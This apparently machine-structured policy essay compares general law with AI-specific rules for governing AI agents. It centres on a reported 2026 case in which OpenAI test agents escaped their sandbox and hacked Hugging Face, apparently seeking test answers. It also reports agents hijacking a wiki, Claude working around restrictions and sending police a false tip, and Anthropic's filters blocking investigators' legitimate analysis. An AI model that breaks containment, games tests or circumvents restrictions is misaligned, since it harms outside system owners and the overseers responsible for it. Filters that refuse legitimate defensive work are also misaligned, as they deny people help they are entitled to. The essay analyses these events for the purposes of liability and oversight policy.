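These criticisms are not equally strong. Few product-safety laws try to share out a product's benefits, so the Act is not unusual in leaving this out, and the GDPR already limits some of the privacy problem. The objection about oversight is stronger. If an employer has to approve every message, the agent saves little time, but if the employer approves only the final shortlist, that is too late for the candidates the agent dropped on Saturday.

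Enforcement is also difficult, because a fault in an agent may involve both the national authorities and the Commission's AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that either has enough technical staff, and think occasional inspections do not suit systems that act continuously.

### What the agent does decides which laws apply

The AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) defend that choice in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, arguing that a functional definition of AI already covers agents and spares lawmakers from amending it whenever designs change. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. They map nine categories of agent to the EU laws that each triggers. The table shows five of these categories in simplified form.

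| Agent | What it might do | Main EU rules | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answer questions, pay refunds | Duty to disclose AI, GDPR | Only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Rank candidates, send rejections | AI Act's full high-risk rules, GDPR on automated decisions | Yes |
| Coding | Write, test and release software | Transparency duties, Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into products | Usually not |
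| Finance | Check invoices, trigger payments | GDPR | Only if it judges creditworthiness |
| Sales | Write to customers, publish posts | Duty to disclose AI, GDPR, ePrivacy rules | Usually not |

Coding agents are subject to some of the lightest requirements in the AI Act, even though they can run programs on a company's servers and change software that other people depend on. A draft European cybersecurity standard lists open-ended code execution as a risk, but the requirements behind it apply only to high-risk systems.

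The difficulty with high-risk agents is that they can change over time. The Act requires a new assessment if a system changes substantially in a way its provider did not plan for. A recruitment agent that remembers past vacancies may gradually start to prefer different people without anyone deciding that it should. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That is defensible for a hiring tool, since an employer who can't explain why the agent's preferences changed probably shouldn't be using it. They recommend that providers start by listing everything the agent can do, every system it connects to and everyone it affects, and that they enforce limits on its access outside the model, so that the model can't bypass them.

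When the paper appeared in April 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on agents. Other governments had started to address them in voluntary documents. In January 2026 Singapore issued a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit an agent's access in advance, name the people responsible for it, choose the points where a person must approve an action, and monitor it after launch. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers security and how an agent can prove its identity and what it is allowed to do.

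Most of this advice would also make sense for an ordinary program that logs in to other systems, but identity matters more for agents. A website owner who can trace a visitor to a named company can at least complain to that company.

### Contracts, employers and products

American contract law already covers software agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If the recruitment agent orders a $2,000 advertisement, the employer probably has to pay for it. Lawmakers had simple ordering systems in mind, but the rule should work for much more capable agents.

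Deals that no sensible person would make are harder. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a Singapore currency exchange, led a trading program owned by the firm B2C2 to sell one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake B2C2 must have known about. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2. They looked at what the programmer had known and intended, because the program was deterministic and did what its author had written. That reasoning is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote out how it would respond.

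Employment law offers another analogy. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, points out that a company is automatically liable for what its staff do on the job, even if it told them not to. An AI agent is legally neither an employee nor a person, so a court would have to stretch the rule to cover one. The Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada to its chatbot's promise reached a similar result without stretching the rule, but a false promise to a customer is a much simpler case than an agent acting on a stranger's computers.

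Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues include among the laws that apply to agent providers, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage. They do not have to prove anyone's state of mind or that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, and courts must consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. A manufacturer that keeps control through updates remains responsible for defects the updates cause. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

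Those changes help people harmed by agents, and none of them is specific to AI. But the directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property and lost data, and it excludes property and data used only for work. If a household agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim, but a candidate whom the recruitment agent wrongly dropped does not, because the directive doesn't cover lost job opportunities. In 2022 the Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

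### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) says it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability, and had kept the models in an environment without direct internet access. The models got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

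The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A supervisor spending one minute on each action would have needed more than seven working weeks to check them all. Chris Painter, METR's president, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that about 1,200 had exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 had taken part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

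Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets and several company credentials, but that Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts. The company rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside investigators and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own, and a week later that they had also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI says its security team found the activity independently, but Reuters reported that the team did so only after Hugging Face's announcement.

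### Who had to report to whom

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. One obstacle to applying this duty to the Hugging Face incident is that it covers models on the market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says that an internal research model was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, was also involved.

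The other obstacle is the word "serious". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only the last category could plausibly fit, and it is doubtful whether copied files and a few days of repairs amount to serious harm of that kind.

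| Rule | Who reports to whom | Did it require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most capable models | Developer to the AI Office | Unclear |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to national authorities | No, since a hacking test is not a listed use |
| California's SB 53 | Developer to a state office | Arguably not |
| Data breach laws | Hacked company to regulators or the people affected | Only if personal data leaked, and then from Hugging Face |

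KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53, which covers only the most serious incidents, also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. LawAI adds that even if a state law did require a report, the report would need to include very little information.

General law did no better here. Breach-notification laws require the hacked company to report the breach. That makes sense when the hacker is a criminal who will never report it, but much less sense when the hacker is a well-known company that could report it itself.

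In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic still told the European Commission about their incidents before the public knew, officials told reporters on 31 July (Foo, 2026). The officials had not decided whether to follow up formally. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine model developers took effect two days later (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It is hard to say whether the companies told the Commission because of the Act, because these powers were about to take effect, or out of courtesy, but having a dedicated AI regulator at least gave them someone to notify.

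### Was anyone liable?

Hugging Face has a plausible claim in negligence, which requires carelessness but no intent. OpenAI had removed the filters on purpose. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admits in its technical report that it missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A court would not have to understand the models to find fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that a court can infer fault from an autonomous car running a red light without examining the car's data.

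Negligence law also gets stricter as people learn what can go wrong. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects that the next company in this position will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. But the first victim has the weakest case. Hugging Face's loss was mostly the cost of cleaning up, and courts in many places are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence.

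The company hasn't sued. It is working with OpenAI on the investigation, and OpenAI has given it access to restricted security tools. General law often depends on a victim who wants to go to court, and a company in the AI business may prefer a partnership with OpenAI to damages.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, therefore brought its own case against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It relies on California's computer-access and unfair competition laws, and bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent responding to the break-in, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. LASST asks only for an order that OpenAI stop accessing other people's computers without permission, not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Public Citizen's later suit against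 five developers uses the same unfair competition law.

Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST claims staff or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The claim relies heavily on willful blindness, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. Even if LASST wins, the order it seeks would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without permission, so agents that escape while nobody is watching might not breach it.

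The complaint also cites AB 316, a Californian law specific to AI, which stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The rule is narrow, since it creates no new duty or regulator, and a claimant must still prove everything else, including knowledge where the underlying law requires it. It is useful because it rules out the defence that a developer of agents would be most tempted to use.

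### Crime without intent

The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differed from the Morris worm. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he adds that a Chinese model doing the same thing would have caused an international crisis.

The Morris worm is a good comparison for AI agents. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He said it was an experiment that went wrong. A jury convicted him, and in 1991 an appeals court upheld the verdict. It held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

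That distinction is OpenAI's best defence. Morris wrote a program to get into other people's machines, and it worked better than he intended, whereas OpenAI's staff told models to attack targets inside a closed test, and the models went outside it. The Act punishes reckless damage only if the access was intentional. To convict a company, prosecutors generally have to find an employee with the necessary state of mind, and the models are not employees. If staff had seen the agents break out and let them carry on, that defence might fail. Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI had detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

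Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September that existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair practices might apply to the company. But he expected a lot of "confusing case law" and wanted Congress to consider strict liability for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it." Ohm's proposal might not have covered the Hugging Face incident, where nobody was hurt and the target was a website for software developers.

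An article in Tech Policy Press proposes making AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm, so that a court could put a convicted company on probation and supervise its safety programme. Probation would fit the case better than a fine, which OpenAI could easily pay, but the proposal would require new legislation.

Lina Khan argues that officials can and must use existing laws to hold AI companies liable, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). The evidence so far mostly supports her on civil law, because negligence and consumer protection claims do not require intent. Her position is weaker on criminal law, where prosecutors have no straightforward charge to bring.

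### What officials did

State attorneys general acted first, using general law. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The states said the company might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records, protect staff who spoke up, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama sent a subpoena on 24 August.

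Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO, says California's attorney general is also investigating OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI needed Bonta's clearance to restructure, and signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety of each model. That agreement may give Bonta more control over OpenAI's safety practices than any Californian AI statute does, but it applies only to OpenAI.

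Florida's attorney general went furthest, asking a court on 28 September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology. Senators of both parties sent the company questions. In early November, the Rappaport Forum at Harvard Law School discussed how government should respond, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026).

No court has yet held OpenAI liable for the breach. Still, these officials could demand documents within weeks without a statute about agents, while AI-specific laws that should have required the company to report left room to argue that it didn't have to.

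### Who notices?

Reporting duties help only if somebody notices the incident. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and exchanged some 18,000 posts there over two months. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or a regulator. OpenAI then filed an incident report with the European Commission, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that it is unclear which deadline applied, because nobody has shown any measurable harm.

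Anthropic has had similar trouble. Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, notes that Claude reached the internet through an open path in the three break-ins that Anthropic first found in its test records, while OpenAI's models had to break out in the Hugging Face breach. In a negligence claim, leaving a path open may be worse for the company than having safeguards that a very capable model got past.

On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

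One of those actions fell outside both kinds of law. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). A person who knowingly sends police a false tip may commit a crime, but nobody at Anthropic knew about this one. SB 53 did not require a report because the tip injured no one, and the tip caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

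A rule could address this by requiring developers to log what their agents do on outside systems and to tell the owner of any system an agent enters or misuses, even if no one is harmed. General law places no such duty on the company that caused the intrusion. Existing AI statutes do not clearly impose one either, but adding one to them would be easier because they already identify the developers and an office to receive reports. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worries that policymakers don't know how many incidents there are. LawAI counts four organisations that announced serious containment failures within a few weeks of one another: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Most AI laws would not cover the institute, which is a government body.

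Schneier is more pessimistic. In Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he argues that regulation would have to be global to work, which he thinks is close to impossible, and that policy should turn to defence. He may well be right about criminals who run open models on their own machines, but his argument is less convincing for the incidents of 2026, which began in the test environments of a few organisations that governments can easily find.

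Special treatment of AI can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, the models' safety filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own computers, using an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

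## Can the two approaches be combined, and who should regulate?

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed gaps in both general law and AI statutes. Most governments already use both kinds of law, so they mainly disagree about how to divide the work between the two and which officials should do it.

### Special rules for a few companies

One way to combine the two approaches is to leave the uses of AI to general law and write special rules only for the companies that build the most capable systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for such rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

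They prefer this trigger to a compute threshold partly because of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Officials would also have to decide whether training computation includes failed runs or the generation of artificial training data. If a regulated model invents a more efficient design, they would have to decide whether the law covers the next model, which needed far less computation. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would have a worse fault, because a company could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

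Some risks also don't belong to any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A skilled agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology might become dangerous when used with a weak model that has that knowledge. An entity-based law can cover all these risks, and it can require reports at regular intervals, so nobody has to define what counts as a "new model". Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a firm's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight.

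They are just as critical of rules about uses. A 2025 Texas bill covered AI that affected people's access to jobs. Read literally, it might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

A developer could try to escape a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Low-cost imitation by smaller firms is a bigger problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many of these firms, though they think the leading firms would still need rules of their own. They also leave open how strict those rules should be, with options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

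### Broad duties and detailed codes

A legislature can instead impose a broad duty and let a regulator fill in the detail. Britain did this with the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the regulator issues codes of practice for particular dangers. Breaking a code is not an offence in itself, but an employer that does so has to show that it met the duty some other way. The regulator can revise a code, with a minister's consent, far more easily than Parliament can amend an Act.

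A committee of MPs and peers wants something similar for AI, with principles in statute and the detail in codes (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The European Parliament study's long-term model has no AI Act and would rely even more heavily on general duties.

It is hard to know what belongs in the code. Factory inspectors could draw on more than a century of accidents. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A code for frontier models would therefore have to concentrate on testing, security and reporting for now.

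### Laws that expire

Paul Ohm, who testified to the Senate after the Hugging Face break-in, made an unusual case for specific laws in his 2010 article *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*. A neutral surveillance law gives the police the same power over each new technology, even if no one has considered the consequences. In 2001, for example, Congress extended a rule about recording dialled telephone numbers to internet addressing information in general, and investigators have since been able to apply it to new services without another vote. A specific law stops working when the technology changes, so officials have to argue for the power again in the legislature.

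The argument is weaker for safety rules than for surveillance powers, because people lose protection when a safety rule lapses but keep their privacy when a surveillance power does.

Legislators can also force a new decision by writing an expiry date into a law, but that decision may have little to do with the law's merits. A 2015 US statute that helps companies share information about cyberattacks had broad support from both parties, yet it lapsed at the end of September 2025, as a funding dispute shut down the government. Congress revived it six weeks later. By contrast, Congress kept extending a temporary limit on the regulation of commercial spaceflight. An expiry date probably works best when a regulator must publish evidence beforehand, so that legislators can base their decision on it.

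### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Rules that fall on only one company in the supply chain can backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* with a game between a developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it into a product such as a hiring tool. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. Finally, the developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer.

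In the simplest version, safety is a single number: *a* when the developer has finished and *b* in the final product. Safer products earn more, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. If the companies split the revenue equally and all the other constants are 1, their profits are

developer: b/2 − a²

specialist: b/2 − (b − a)²

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level (a) | Final safety (b) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
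|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 for the specialist makes the product less safe, even though the product was already safer than that without it. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, so it spends nothing on safety and leaves the specialist to pay. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone reduces the product's safety, by up to a quarter, while a minimum of 0.5 or more can't.

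Legal minimums for both companies can leave both better off, because each would gain if the other invested more but cannot trust the other to do so without a legal obligation. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that companies always obey the rules, and that nobody outside the two companies gets hurt. It also assumes that the specialist never makes the AI less safe, although in practice further training can weaken an AI's safeguards. It doesn't distinguish AI-specific rules from general ones. Still, it is a useful warning about general law, which falls mainly on the companies that deploy AI. Discrimination law should not backfire if it demands more of employers than the market does, but a weak version of it might.

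### Britain's experiment

Britain has tried to govern AI through the regulators it already had. In 2020 an official committee on standards in public life concluded that the country did not need a new AI regulator but that existing ones must adapt, as ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reported. A government white paper of March 2023 made this national policy. It set out five principles with no legal force: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to challenge decisions. Each regulator would apply them in its own field.

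The regulators for competition, privacy, communications and finance coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, founded in 2020. In 2024 they piloted a service that gave companies a joint answer to questions that involved more than one regulator. The forum can't give its members orders, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, is not a member.

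Regulators have also been short of money. In February 2024 the government offered them £10 million to build their AI expertise, which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called clearly insufficient. The equality commission's budget stayed at about £17 million a year for most of the past decade.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the UK government of the time said it would legislate only if existing legal powers and voluntary measures proved inadequate. Labour promised a law for the most powerful models in July 2024 but has not introduced one. Regulators told Parliament that they were technology-neutral and could act only on how people use AI. The communications, privacy and equality regulators cannot approve or refuse new AI products, according to Computer Weekly.

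The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026). The committee found the existing law patchy and objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations using their systems. It wants to ban some uses, require prior approval for high-risk systems, and prohibit very powerful systems that could cause widespread harm, including by evading human control. The government made no commitments by its deadline to reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

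A second committee, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, reported on 18 November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to halt a release. The AI Security Institute can test models only if companies let it. The committee doesn't think one kind of law will be enough, and proposes combining targeted rules, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

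On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wants countries to agree on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence, on top of an earlier £200 million. Burnham announced no AI bill but promised to pass a largely technology-neutral cyber security bill, which would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

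### Brussels, Washington and the risk of capture

The AI Office in Brussels has the powers that British MPs want. The European Commission planned for 140 staff when it set it up in 2024, and the office has to supervise every large developer that sells models in Europe.

| | Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests frontier models | AI Security Institute | AI Office | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
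| Legal right of access | No | Yes | Not by statute |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody, under an AI-specific power | The Commission | The administration has done so, on unspecified criteria |
| Resources | £100 million at its launch in 2023 | 140 planned staff | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under an earlier name |

The American entry about releases comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which said in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models. That may be the strongest control any government has over frontier AI, but nobody has specified the criteria, so developers can't comply with them and the public can't tell whether they concern safety or politics.

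Americans have proposed a government AI agency several times. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that an agency should license the most capable models, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed one. Congress didn't create it. Officials are now considering a self-regulatory body instead, according to Lawfare. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Under the Lawfare proposal, every frontier developer would have to obey the new body's rules but could appeal to the supervising agency and then to the courts. A writer for the Cato Institute, which usually defends existing law, also treats the stockbrokers' regulator as a possible example and says that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks.

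The obvious worry is that the companies would capture their regulator. The stockbrokers' body has thousands of member firms with competing interests, whereas a frontier AI body might have fewer than ten, most of them wanting the same things. A specialist government agency can be captured too. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

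A regulator that oversees many industries is harder for any one industry to capture. But if it lacks AI expertise, it may have to accept what developers tell it, which would have much the same effect as capture. The AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it depends on the companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason not to offend them. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence for whichever body held it.

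### The fight over state laws

In the United States, there is also a dispute about who should choose between special and general rules. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Many companies want Congress to override these laws, a step lawyers call pre-emption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The ban exempted general laws that treated AI like other comparable systems, so a state could have kept enforcing its discrimination law but not a special law on AI hiring tools. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI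 laws in court.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is mostly right. Federal law overrides state law, but an executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and agencies can override state law only within powers Congress has given them.

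In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

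The 2025 ban would have pre-empted state law and left developers mainly under general law. The 2026 draft would also pre-empt state law, but it would replace state frontier laws with a federal one and leave states some room to regulate uses, depending on how courts read "development". The states would get their powers back after three years unless Congress acted, so the companies that want a single national rule would be under pressure to get Congress to decide again.

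Congress had not passed any such law by early December 2026, and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois still stood. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects November's midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

### Four tests

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that a rule works best when lawmakers identify the harm precisely and target whoever is best placed to prevent it. Four questions, which partly overlap with Shavell's conditions, help lawmakers do both.

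| | Hiring bias | Chatbot defamation | Help with a biological weapon | Runaway agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can harm arise before any regulated use? | No | No | Yes | Yes, even during testing |
| Can money compensate for it? | Mostly | Mostly | No | Only if the damage is small |
| Who holds the information? | Employer and supplier | Victim and developer | Mainly the developer | Developer, if it kept logs |
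| Can officials observe the trigger and update it? | Yes | Yes | Only through a proxy | Only through a proxy |

*Hiring bias* can be left to general law, except that applicants lack information and so need record-keeping duties like those Herbosch proposes. Illinois and California already have rules on automated hiring. Such rules also have to be enforced, and an equality regulator with £17 million a year can't examine many hiring tools.

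Chatbot defamation has the least need for special rules. Victims can read the accusation once someone shows it to them, and courts have been assessing damage to reputations for centuries. But victims can't see how often the chatbot makes such mistakes or whether the developer knew. A court can order the developer to disclose that, although few people can afford to sue. A right to correction, like the one in the GDPR, would help more than a new regulator, and it could apply equally to search engines and newspapers.

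The answer to every question is the opposite for *Help with a biological weapon*, which makes it the strongest case for special rules on frontier developers. Those rules would not cover a model that anyone can download from a developer abroad, so governments would still need general controls on ordering DNA.

The two approaches would handle a runaway AI agent differently. If the agent damages another company's servers for a few days, negligence law can deal with the cost. But a larger escape could be impossible to reverse, and it might happen before the developer has sold anything. An entity-based rule would apply even before a sale, so it could cover containment and logging during training and testing.
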